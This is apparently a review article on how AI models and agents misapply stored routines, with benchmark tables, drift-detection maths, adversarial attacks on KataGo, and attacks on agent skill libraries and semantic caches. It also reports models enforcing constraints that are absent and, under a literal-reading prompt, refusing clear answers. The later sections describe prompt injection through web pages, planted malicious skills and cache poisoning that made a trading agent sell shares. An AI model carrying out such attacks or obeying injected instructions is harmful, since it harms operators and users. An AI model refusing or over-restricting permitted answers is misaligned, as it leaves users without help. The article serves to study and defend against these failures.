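The cautious action respects the constraint, such as driving to the car wash. A model that takes the cautious action whenever the constraint applies and never otherwise has S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would score perfectly on a test where the constraint always applies.

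The ten models answered each version seven times, as they stood in July 2026:

| Model | Cautious action, constraint applies | Cautious action, constraint absent | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
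| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Every model applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones, although the car-wash question had suggested that missed constraints were the main problem. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious action whether or not the constraint applied. It would rank first on a test that only counted missed constraints, but it ranks fourth on selectivity.

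The size of the distortion is easy to work out. If a test has equal numbers of both versions, a model's overall accuracy is (1 + S)/2. GPT-5.4 therefore scores about 81% on the full test but 92% on the half where the constraint applies. The one-sided score exceeds the two-sided score by half the difference between the model's two error rates:

½ × [P(applies an absent constraint) − P(misses a real one)].

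DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error (0.82 to 0.92). The human score is also on the high side, because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. People who had no part in the selection would probably agree with the official answers somewhat less often.

The models still did worst when an object had to be at the destination, taking the cautious action in 73% of these cases, against at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. On average, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. Stating the constraint outright helped the models that tended to miss it. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than an equally long clause about the couch's colour. The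 difference was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other seven models.

### Prompts that seem to help

An instruction to look for hidden requirements should help a model that misses them, but it could also make the model infer requirements that don't exist. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Selectivity improved by more than chance could explain in only one of the 12 combinations, where breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's S by 0.04.

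A fourth prompt instructed the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1 still chose the cautious action almost every time the constraint applied, so a test of only those cases would have shown no harm. But when the constraint was absent, it chose that action 31 percentage points more often than before, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

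The evidence on listing conditions is less consistent. On the 500-question test, this prompt raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, it lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04. One-sided scoring cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 improved on the 500-question test both with the constraint (by 11 points) and without it (by 12). The two tests also differ in wording, answer format and scoring, any of which could matter. Llama 4 Scout's overall gain on the 500-question test came from questions without the constraint, where its score rose from 28% to 58%. Its score with the constraint, which the prompt was supposed to improve, fell from 67% to 57%.

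Scoring can also make a model appear to fail when it hasn't. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When its instructions included only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes. When they also described the original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the constraint was absent. Like the models in the test, the grader enforced a constraint that no longer applied. The 500-question test used a grader with this kind of information, so its scores on questions without the constraint may be too low.

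### How much the altered puzzles can prove

The altered-puzzle tests have the opposite problem from a car-wash test with only one version. The familiar answer is wrong for the altered puzzles, so a model could do well on them by assuming that every familiar puzzle contains a trick. That assumption would lower its score on the original puzzles.

Low scores on altered puzzles are therefore stronger evidence than high ones. In the tests by Malek and colleagues and Yan and colleagues, most models solved the originals and failed the altered versions, as one would expect if they relied on the familiar solution. The results on the rewritten puzzles about football fans strengthen that conclusion. A high score on altered puzzles means little without the score on the originals. On the 64 puzzles, o3's two scores are about equal, so a general suspicion of tricks is unlikely to explain its improvement.

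The same caution applies to remedies. The table gives the results of two of them, with the average of the two scores as a rough counterpart to accuracy on CORE-100:

| Model and remedy | Original problems | Altered problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning cut to 2,000 tokens | 73% → 29% | 30% → 51% | 51% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, told to read literally | 82% → 44% | 21% → 32% | 51% → 38% |
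| o1, told to read literally | 86% → 86% | 30% → 41% | 58% → 64% |

All three changes improved results on the altered problems, but only o1 became better at telling the altered and original versions apart. Yan and colleagues found that the instruction made models too strict on the originals. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, the models questioned the definition of fairness and would not give a clear answer. An average that gives both versions equal weight also overstates the benefit of such remedies, because most people who ask about a famous puzzle want the usual version.

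Even a model that passes both versions may not treat the constraint as decisive. In another sweep, Li and colleagues made the cheaper business unable to provide the service the customer needed, and varied its price from $0 to $500. Five of the six models made the right choice at every price. Yet each model's preference still moved with the price in much the same way as when the cheaper business could do the job. For those five, the constraint outweighed every price tested, but a stronger incentive might still reverse the decision.

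## Routines that go out of date

The experimenters who altered familiar puzzles knew which fact they had changed. Shops, software and customers also change, usually without notice, and an agent may go on using a routine that suited the old conditions. Whether the routine still works depends on what changed. Its accuracy is

accuracy = Σ P(x) × R(x),

where x stands for each kind of case, P(x) is how often that kind arrives, and R(x) is 1 if the routine's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

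A change in which inputs arrive affects only P(x). The shop's season of promotions was such a change, and it lowered the shopping routine's accuracy only by triggering an existing fault more often. A routine without such a fault would stay correct for any mix of orders.

A change in the right response affects R(x). Suppose the shop starts adding a $3 fee at the checkout to the $4 almonds. The product page looks the same, but the $6 almonds are now the cheapest, so the routine fails on an order it used to get right. The routine would still work after an ordinary price rise, because it reads the prices each time, but it misses the fee because it treats the listed price as the full price.

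Cao describes adapting a program to six versions of one web shop. The code that read the pages and pressed the buttons needed repairs for the third, fourth and fifth versions, but the written method for finding the cheapest item of each kind apparently needed none. The evidence is weak because a person helped throughout and the program never used the written method, but it illustrates that the details of a procedure can go out of date before its general plan does.

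A change in the goal also affects R(x), such as when a customer starts to care about the price per gram. If 100 g of almonds costs $4 and 200 g costs $6, the routine still picks the $4 packet, although the $6 packet is now the right choice.

These changes also differ in how easy they are to notice. The agent's operator can detect a new mix of orders by counting the orders of each kind, without knowing the right answer for any of them. A hidden fee shows up only in the results. A new goal may not show up even in the results if the operator still scores each purchase by its total price.

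### Skills for software agents

Much of the recent evidence on routines going out of date concerns agents' stored skills. A typical skill is a short text file that lists when to use it, what must be true beforehand, which steps to take and how to check the result. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found that researchers used "skill" for at least six different things, from Python functions to small additions to a network's weights.

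Public skills have multiplied much faster than tests of them. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one website listed over 90,000 installable skills early in the year and more than 1.55 million by September.

A skill can stop working without anyone editing it when the tools and data formats around it change, as Jiang and colleagues note in *SoK*. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of such change, including moved web addresses and new login methods, and points out that a changed value matters only if the skill depends on it.

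### What skills add and what they break

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on tasks that had not changed, which gives a baseline for asking how skills age. Two software agents retried command-line tasks that they sometimes solved and sometimes failed, using material from five earlier attempts at each task. They received either "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of the attempts, or a "skill", a short set of instructions that a language model had distilled from the same attempts.

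Without any memory, the agents solved 53% of tasks on average. These are the averages with memory, across both agents and three sets of tasks:

| Earlier attempts | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 57% | 74% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 57% | 69% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 60% | 68% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 58% | 66% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 51% | 63% |
| 5 failures | 46% | 46% |

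A skill can be harmful from the day it is stored. Skills written only from failed attempts did worse than no memory in all six pairings of agent and task set, while those written from successful attempts helped a great deal. The model that wrote the skills also needed to know which attempts had succeeded. In one setting with three successes and two failures, Gemini solved 75% of tasks with a skill written from labelled attempts, 40% with one written from unlabelled attempts, and 50% without memory.

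The researchers also compared single runs of one agent under all three conditions. In 528 comparisons, it succeeded 59.1% of the time without memory, 55.9% with workflow memory and 61.9% with a skill. The success rate with a skill was 6.1 percentage points higher than with workflow memory (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4), but only 2.8 points higher than without memory, and that interval includes zero (−2.3 to 8.0). Each task appears six times in this sample, apparently with the same no-memory run each time, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

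A language model then judged how each skill had affected the run. In 65.7% of runs, it classified the effect as "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps or checks. In only 4.5%, it classified the effect as supplying missing knowledge. These percentages don't measure how much each effect contributed to the improvement. In one example, the agent had to speed up a shop's checkout page without skipping any of the outside services it relied on. With workflow memory, the agent's page took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. With the skill, which included advice to start every request as early as possible, the page took about 712 milliseconds.

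The same judge sorted the failures. The percentages are shares of all runs in each condition:

| Type of failure | No memory | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Managing background services | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Corrupted commands or code | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
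| Checking the work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Running out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Misapplying or ignoring the skill's guidance | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Limits of ability or safety rules | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Skills reduced failures in the first six rows from 37.3% to 23.5%, but failures in the last three rows rose from 3.6% to 14.8%. Most of the rise came from agents that followed a skill mechanically, missed one of its conditions or ignored it. Overall, skills reduced failures by only 2.6 points, because the failures they added offset most of those they prevented.

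The labels are rough, since the judge classed 10.4% of the no-memory runs as successes guided by a skill, though those runs had no skills to use. The study also provides little evidence about how skills go out of date, because each agent used a skill on the same task it came from. If agents misapply skills this often under favourable conditions, they would probably do so more often after the task has changed.

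### Choosing from a growing library

An agent with many skills also has to pick the right ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers put between 5 and 100 skills in the agent's environment, including those that the test's designers had matched to the task. Precision, the share of the skills an agent used that were matched to the task, fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100.

However, the agents' average success rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. An agent that opens the right skill along with 29 others has a precision of 3.3%, but it may still find what it needs. At 100 skills, agents still used between 54% and 74% of the matched skills. A skill written for a related task can also help. But the experiment had no condition without skills, so steady success could also mean that the skills made little difference.

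When the agents only had to name useful skills, without doing the task, precision fell much less, from 70.0% to 63.7%. Similar distractors made this harder. With them, precision was 53% among five skills and 44% among 100, compared with around 78% at both sizes when the distractors were unrelated. Old versions of a skill are likely to be very similar to the current one, so a library that keeps them may create this difficulty.

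### Experience carried over to other tasks

Some of a routine's assumptions may not hold on a different task, just as they may stop holding when the world changes. Experience with one task can make performance on another worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave a coding agent memories from five sets of programming tasks and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. General lessons, such as writing a quick test after each fix, raised average success from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw traces of earlier commands raised the average to only 53.4%, and they lowered success on two of the six sets, from 31.5% to 27.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 66.7% to 58.3% on MLGym-Bench. The MLGym-Bench percentages fit a set of 12 tasks, so that drop may amount to a single task.

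The agent failed some tasks with memory that it had solved without it. Sometimes a memory from a superficially similar task led the agent to make false assumptions. In other cases, a stored checking routine made the agent confident after a superficial test, or the agent applied a generally good practice that conflicted with the task's requirements. In a C++ project, one agent used a method for writing files in the language R. Another followed a trace that included a command with a setting the software library did not accept, although the trace also contained the resulting error message.

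General lessons have less to go out of date, because they contain fewer details that a new task can contradict. The amount of work that a skill covers seems to matter for the same reason. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, tested 11 models on three sets of long tasks and compared skills that summarised a whole task with skills that summarised one step of it:

| Skill covers | Written as text | Written as code |
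|---|---|---|
| A whole task | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
| One subtask | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

The figures are average changes in success compared with the same agent without skills. Two tasks may share a subtask, such as logging in, and differ in everything else. A skill for the whole task ties the shared subtask to steps the next task doesn't need. LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific in a similar way.

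Text may transfer better than code because the agent can adapt instructions as it reads them, whereas a stored function runs as written. Results for individual models also varied widely around the averages. On one set of tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 27.3% without skills, 17.0% with text skills for whole tasks and 1.0% with code skills, while Qwen3-235B-A22B improved from 7.4% to 18.0% with the same kind of text skill.

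Public skills show even less average benefit. Han and colleagues tested 98 of them on programming tasks written to exercise each skill, using four combinations of model and agent software. Average scores rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm and 92 had no detectable effect. With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so these six are not strong evidence by themselves.

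The records of the agents' actions are more convincing. One skill raised scores by 17.7 points because it led agents to use a software library that the tasks expected. Another skill, on running several operations at once in Python, lowered scores by 17.0 points. Its templates were so concrete that agents followed them instead of the task's explicit instructions, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

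The software that uses a skill can change as well. When Han and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the agent software around it, 40 of the 98 skills went from helping to hurting or the reverse. Many of these effects were close to zero, so some reversals are probably noise. Still, an operator who upgrades an agent cannot assume that its old skills will have the same effect.

### Repairs that damage a skill

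Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILL-KD* that repeated small repairs, made after each failure to keep a skill current, can make the skill worse. They call this "skill drift", although here the skill changes while the world stays the same.

In one system, a weaker model and a stronger model attempt the same task, and a third agent writes a rule to help the weaker model match the stronger one. The system keeps the rule only if the weaker model then succeeds, so each rule it keeps has been shown to work on only one case.

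One rule covered how the model should copy numbers from documents. After one failure, an agent edited the rule to keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit dropped units that the question already mentioned, and another changed the treatment of currency. Each edit was reasonable for its own case, but the agent making it could not see the cases behind the earlier ones. In a set of spreadsheet tasks, the number of rules grew to 50, some tied to particular cells. A later edit also turned a correct rule for calculating bonuses into general advice to write working code, removing much of its detail.

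Shi and colleagues solved this by keeping a history of every edit, with links to the attempts that prompted it. The agent could then separate the conflicting cases into stable rules and merge the repetitive ones, which reduced the 50 spreadsheet rules to 6. Across five sets of tasks, the average score was 66.8 with the history, 58.7 without it, and 43.5 for a model with no skills.

About two-thirds of the difference between 66.8 and 58.7 comes from one set of 124 mathematics questions, where the score was 54.8 with the history and 27.4 without it. Each score also comes from only one evaluation, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the cause is fairly clear from the examples. When a rule is stored without the evidence for it, the next editor can't tell which parts are essential.

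### Mismatched routines that did no harm

In the main part of his study, Cao tested whether a model makes errors when a shopping order doesn't match the stored routine. He gave the model, qwen3:8b, orders for several units, orders with a bundle discount, and orders that came with a table instead of the expected search pages. In the hardest version, the model had to work out from group labels which items qualified for the discount.

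Cao ran each task once with the original routine, once with a paraphrase, once with a version adapted for tables and once with no routine. None of the 32 runs produced the error he had predicted for that task. On the discount task, for example, the model answered $7 every time, not the $8 he had predicted. Unlike a Soar rule, a written routine is only advice, so the model can read it and do something else.

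The result covers one model with 8 billion parameters, one run per combination and short prompts that contained every necessary fact. Only nine of the runs combined a decisive discount with a stored routine that ignored discounts. The model made no errors in those nine, but even if they were a random sample, its true error rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The runs also don't show whether the model ignored the routine or started to follow it and then corrected itself.

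Cao suggests that having the facts in plain view may have protected the model, and proposes making them harder to find in the next test. Han and colleagues' agents followed a skill's templates despite explicit instructions to the contrary, which suggests that having the facts in plain view is not always enough. However, their tasks were much longer, and the agents had concrete templates to copy.

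### When a routine is worth the risk

If a routine might go out of date, an agent could avoid the problem by reasoning through every case, but it would lose all the savings. A simple calculation shows when the routine is still worthwhile. Suppose that

- each use saves c while the routine is correct
- the world changes with probability h per use
- D uses pass before anyone discovers the change
- each of those uses costs L more than reasoning would have.

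On average, the agent gets 1/h uses between changes and saves c on each, for a total of c/h. It then loses D × L before someone fixes the routine. The routine pays if c/h is greater than D × L, or equivalently if

c > h × D × L.

Suppose the shopping routine saves 1 cent of computing per order and the shop makes a harmful change once in 1,000 orders. The savings between changes come to 1,000 × $0.01 = $10. After a change, each order costs $1 too much, a net loss of 99 cents once the saved computing is counted. If somebody notices after 10 orders, the loss is $9.90 and the routine still saves slightly more than it loses. If nobody notices until 20 orders have gone through, the loss is $19.80 and the agent would have done better to reason through every order.

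The rule leaves out the cost of the repair. If a repair costs K, the condition becomes c > h × (D × L + K). The rule also uses averages, so it is a poor guide when a single error could be disastrous. If nobody ever discovers the change, D has no limit, and a routine that saved money for years can eventually lose more than it saved.

### Detecting a decline from results

Since D matters so much, the operator needs a way to notice when a routine starts to fail. Jiang and colleagues found little automatic detection of such failures in current skill systems, and suggested monitoring how each skill's results differ from its past record.

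A standard method from industrial quality control is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose a routine normally succeeds 95% of the time and the operator wants to know if this falls to 70%. Each result adds a score to a running total. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely that result would be after the fall than before it:

- **Success:** ln(0.70 / 0.95) = −0.31
- **Failure:** ln(0.30 / 0.05) = +1.79

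The operator resets the total to zero if it drops below zero, and investigates when it reaches a chosen threshold. For example, starting from zero, the sequence success, failure, success, failure, failure gives totals of 0, 1.79, 1.49, 3.28 and 5.07.

Without the reset, a good record would hide later failures. A routine that works normally loses about 0.2 points per use on average, so after 1,000 uses its total would be around −200. If its success rate then fell to 70%, the total would take about 600 more uses to get back to zero.

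A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. A threshold of ln(A) gives roughly one false alarm per A uses, or fewer. For one in 10,000, the threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21, which six failures in a row would exceed. After the success rate falls from p₀ to p₁, the total rises on average by

I = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

per use. This is the information that each result carries about the change. The expected delay is therefore approximately

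D ≈ ln(A) / I.

| Fall in success rate | Information per result | Uses before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 70% | 0.324 | 28 |
| 95% to 90% | 0.0207 | 446 |

The smaller fall is one-fifth the size but takes 16 times as long to detect, because a few extra failures look much like bad luck. It can also cost more in total. Suppose each failure costs $1, each use of the routine still saves 1 cent, and general reasoning would have kept the success rate at 95%. After the fall to 70%, the routine loses 24 cents per use for 28 uses, or $6.72. After the fall to 90%, it loses only 4 cents per use, but for 446 uses, or $17.84. If there is one change per 1,000 uses, the routine saves $10 between changes, which is enough to cover the loss from the larger fall but not from the smaller one.

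These delays hold only if the operator learns promptly whether each use succeeded. The shopping routine's errors are hard to see, because a customer who pays $8 may never find out that $7 was possible. If the operator checks only one purchase in ten, chosen at random, the delays grow to 280 and 4,460 uses. If the operator checks purchases against an old goal, the checks may never raise an alarm.

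An alarm also doesn't show why the success rate fell. The right answers may have changed, or more of the orders may be difficult. In the second case, the routine still works as well as before on ordinary orders, and replacing it everywhere would lose the savings it provides there.

### Declines confined to rare inputs

Suppose one order in 1,000 comes from a customer with a peanut allergy, and the maker of a popular brand of crackers starts using peanut oil. A routine that used to get 95% of these orders right now gets them all wrong, while its other results stay the same. Its overall success rate falls from 95% to 94.905%.

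The problem barely changes the overall success rate, so each result then carries about 0.0000095 units of information, and the formula gives a delay of roughly 970,000 uses. By then, about 970 customers with allergies would have placed orders, and chance would have caused about 97 false alarms. That delay is no longer meaningful, because a false alarm would almost certainly come first, and the operator couldn't connect it with the crackers. Lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms.

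A separate total for customers with allergies would work much better. If the operator watches that group for a fall from 95% to 5%, each failure adds ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and four failures in a row cross the same threshold of 9.21. That would take about 4,000 orders overall. But the operator would have to know in advance to track these customers separately, and four of them would receive crackers containing peanut oil before the alarm.

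## Inputs chosen to make a routine fail

A fault that affects one order in 1,000 does limited damage when orders arrive by chance, but it can do far more if someone who profits from it chooses the orders. Accuracy is the sum of P(x) × R(x) over all inputs x, where P(x) is the probability that x arrives and R(x) is the probability that the routine handles it correctly. An adversary who controls P(x) can submit an input with R(x) = 0 every time.

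Average-case reliability is the value of that sum for ordinary inputs. Worst-case reliability is the lowest R(x) among the inputs an attacker could produce. The addition routine that loses the longest carries gets 99.9955% of random five-digit sums right, but its worst-case reliability is zero.

An attacker who tries random sums needs about 22,000 tries on average to find one that makes the routine fail. The attacker then repeats that sum, like the shopkeeper who repeats one bundle, and the routine fails every time. Over a million attempts, it fails nearly 98% of the time. If its developers made the fault ten times rarer, it would still fail on about 78% of attempts.

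Higher average accuracy therefore raises a cost that the attacker pays once. If the search costs S, each success gains the attacker g, and the attack works n times before someone fixes the routine, it pays when

n × g > S.

At a tenth of a cent per try, 22,000 tries cost $22. If each success is worth $1, the attack becomes profitable at the 23rd success. An operator who notices and repairs the fault after ten successes therefore makes the attack unprofitable.

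The argument assumes that the attacker can query the system, or one similar enough to share its faults, and can produce the failing input. It also assumes that the routine responds the same way each time and that the attacker gains again by repeating the input. The best-studied case that meets all these conditions comes from the board game Go.

### Rings of stones in Go

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. A cyclic group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones.

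KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in visits. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its network learns to predict which moves the search will favour, so the network is a routine that stores the results of earlier searches.

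Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their adversary began with a random network, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore had to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights. The adversary would have learned little at first from losing every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

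The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

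Repeating the training against the patched version produced a different attack. The new adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search.

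The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

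### Why more search was not enough

Search is the general reasoning in this system, so one would expect more of it to expose the network's mistake. It did help, but slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the true value for the final row could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

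The likely reason is that the search spends most of its visits on moves the network suggests and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates a doomed ring as safe, the search will keep getting the same wrong estimate until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

### Defences that stopped only old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

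In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of the others, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final network beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds but still often lost to the last one.

For their other defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Most strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues changed the network because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. This would resemble the failure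 of the addition network that could use only two columns to the right.

These are the results for adversaries trained against each network:

| Network and defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023: training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023: more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
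| KataGo, May 2024: positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by the organisation FAR.AI. A newly trained adversary won a substantial share of games against every defence in the table. The figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the networks differ in strength.

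At 512 visits, the vision transformer also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolutional networks are therefore not the root of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions from which it could learn to correct its mistake. Rings would then be rare in training for the same reason that long carries are rare in random sums.

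The nine-round defence shows how narrow learned corrections can be. All the adversaries used rings, in variations that human players find similar and about equally easy to handle. The network learned to handle each variation but not the general principle, much as Soar's older rules for subtraction covered only the digits they were learned from.

A defence against rings does not fix other faults. One adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. The rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack was less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

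The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. One adversary, trained from an early checkpoint with less than 5% of the computing used for the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work as a defence.

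In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network. They report that, in a test using 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the adversary's chance of a successful attack fell from 70% against a convolutional network to 24% against the mixed one. Both networks were fairly small and had learned from human games. The test used recorded attacks, which KataGo's earlier defences had also handled well, so it doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. All these win rates are for networks from 2022 to 2024, and current versions of KataGo may be harder or easier to beat.

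### Attacks on stored skills

Attackers can also target a software agent by controlling a web page, document or shared skill library that it reads. Jiang and colleagues list six kinds of threat to stored skills, some of which don't change the skill itself.

An attacker can trigger a legitimate skill in the wrong situation. Suppose a shop's agent has a skill that refunds customers whose parcels arrive damaged, and its guard checks only for a complaint that mentions damage. A customer with an undamaged parcel can write such a complaint, and the skill will run as designed and issue a refund. Jiang and colleagues also describe instructions hidden in a document or web page that lead an agent to misuse a harmless skill, using privileges the attacker lacks.

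The way agents choose skills can make such attacks easier. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that many platforms index only a skill's name and a one-line description, although skills that do different things can share a description such as "extract table from document". The survey proposes that a skill should run only if the agent currently has permission to use all of the skill's tools. This limits the damage from a wrongly chosen skill, but the refund skill would pass the test because the agent has permission to issue refunds.

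An attacker can also make an unmodified skill fail by changing its environment. For example, a shopkeeper could wait until many shopping agents rely on listed prices, then move part of the price into a checkout fee. Ordinary drift is random in timing and size, but the shopkeeper chooses both. A small drop in the success rate can cost the operator more money than a large one because it takes much longer to detect. In that case, a shopkeeper who gains whatever the operator loses would prefer the small drop.

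Jiang and colleagues give no success rates for either kind of attack. They describe a campaign that placed 1,184 malicious skills in a public registry, partly by copying popular skills under nearly identical names. Because those skills were themselves harmful, the campaign provides little evidence of how often an attacker can make a sound skill fail. The nearest measurement is the earlier finding that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10% of runs without an attack.

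### Cached answers to the wrong question

Researchers have measured attacks on semantic caches more directly. A semantic cache saves a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. It converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer if

similarity(new question, stored question) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The stored answer is a routine and similarity is its trigger. Its applicability condition is that the answer is also right for the new question.

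Some wrong answers follow from the threshold alone. Suppose a stored answer is right for a fraction q of incoming questions, and the cache returns it for a fraction h. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, show that the share of wrong answers among those returned is at least

1 − q / h.

If the answer suits q = 8% of questions and the cache returns it for h = 10%, at least a fifth of the people who receive it get a wrong answer. Lowering the threshold τ raises h, which saves more computing but also raises this minimum. If a cache is strict enough that h is below q, the minimum is zero, so the formula cannot show that every cache is vulnerable.

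The evidence against strict caches is experimental. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker asks a question that has a similar vector to the victim's but a different meaning. The cache stores the answer and later returns it to the victim. Password systems use hash functions, which make such matches very hard to find because the smallest change to the input scrambles the output. A semantic cache can't scramble its vectors this way because it has to match questions that are worded differently.

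Zhang and colleagues used 50 ordinary questions as targets and got the cache to return the planted answer in 87% of attempts, compared with 36% for a simpler search method. The rate was 81% on Amazon's commercial service and 88% on Microsoft's. The attacker did not need to know which model produced the vectors. Attacks designed on one model succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on the same model and 50% to 87% of the time on a different one.

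Errors can spread further when an agent caches its actions. Zhang and colleagues report that an attack cut accuracy from 87% to 3% on tasks that required software tools. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user who asked about market news received a stored response that sold 5,000 shares.

Adding a secret string to every question before computing its vector lowered the rate at which the cache returned planted answers by at most 21 percentage points. Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from planting answers for another, but it loses the savings from sharing answers.

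Liang, Wang and colleagues (*LaCache*, 2026) propose checking the answer as well as the question. When the cache finds a match, a small language model writes about the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. They report that this reduced successful attacks to nearly zero while keeping over 90% of the legitimate reuse.

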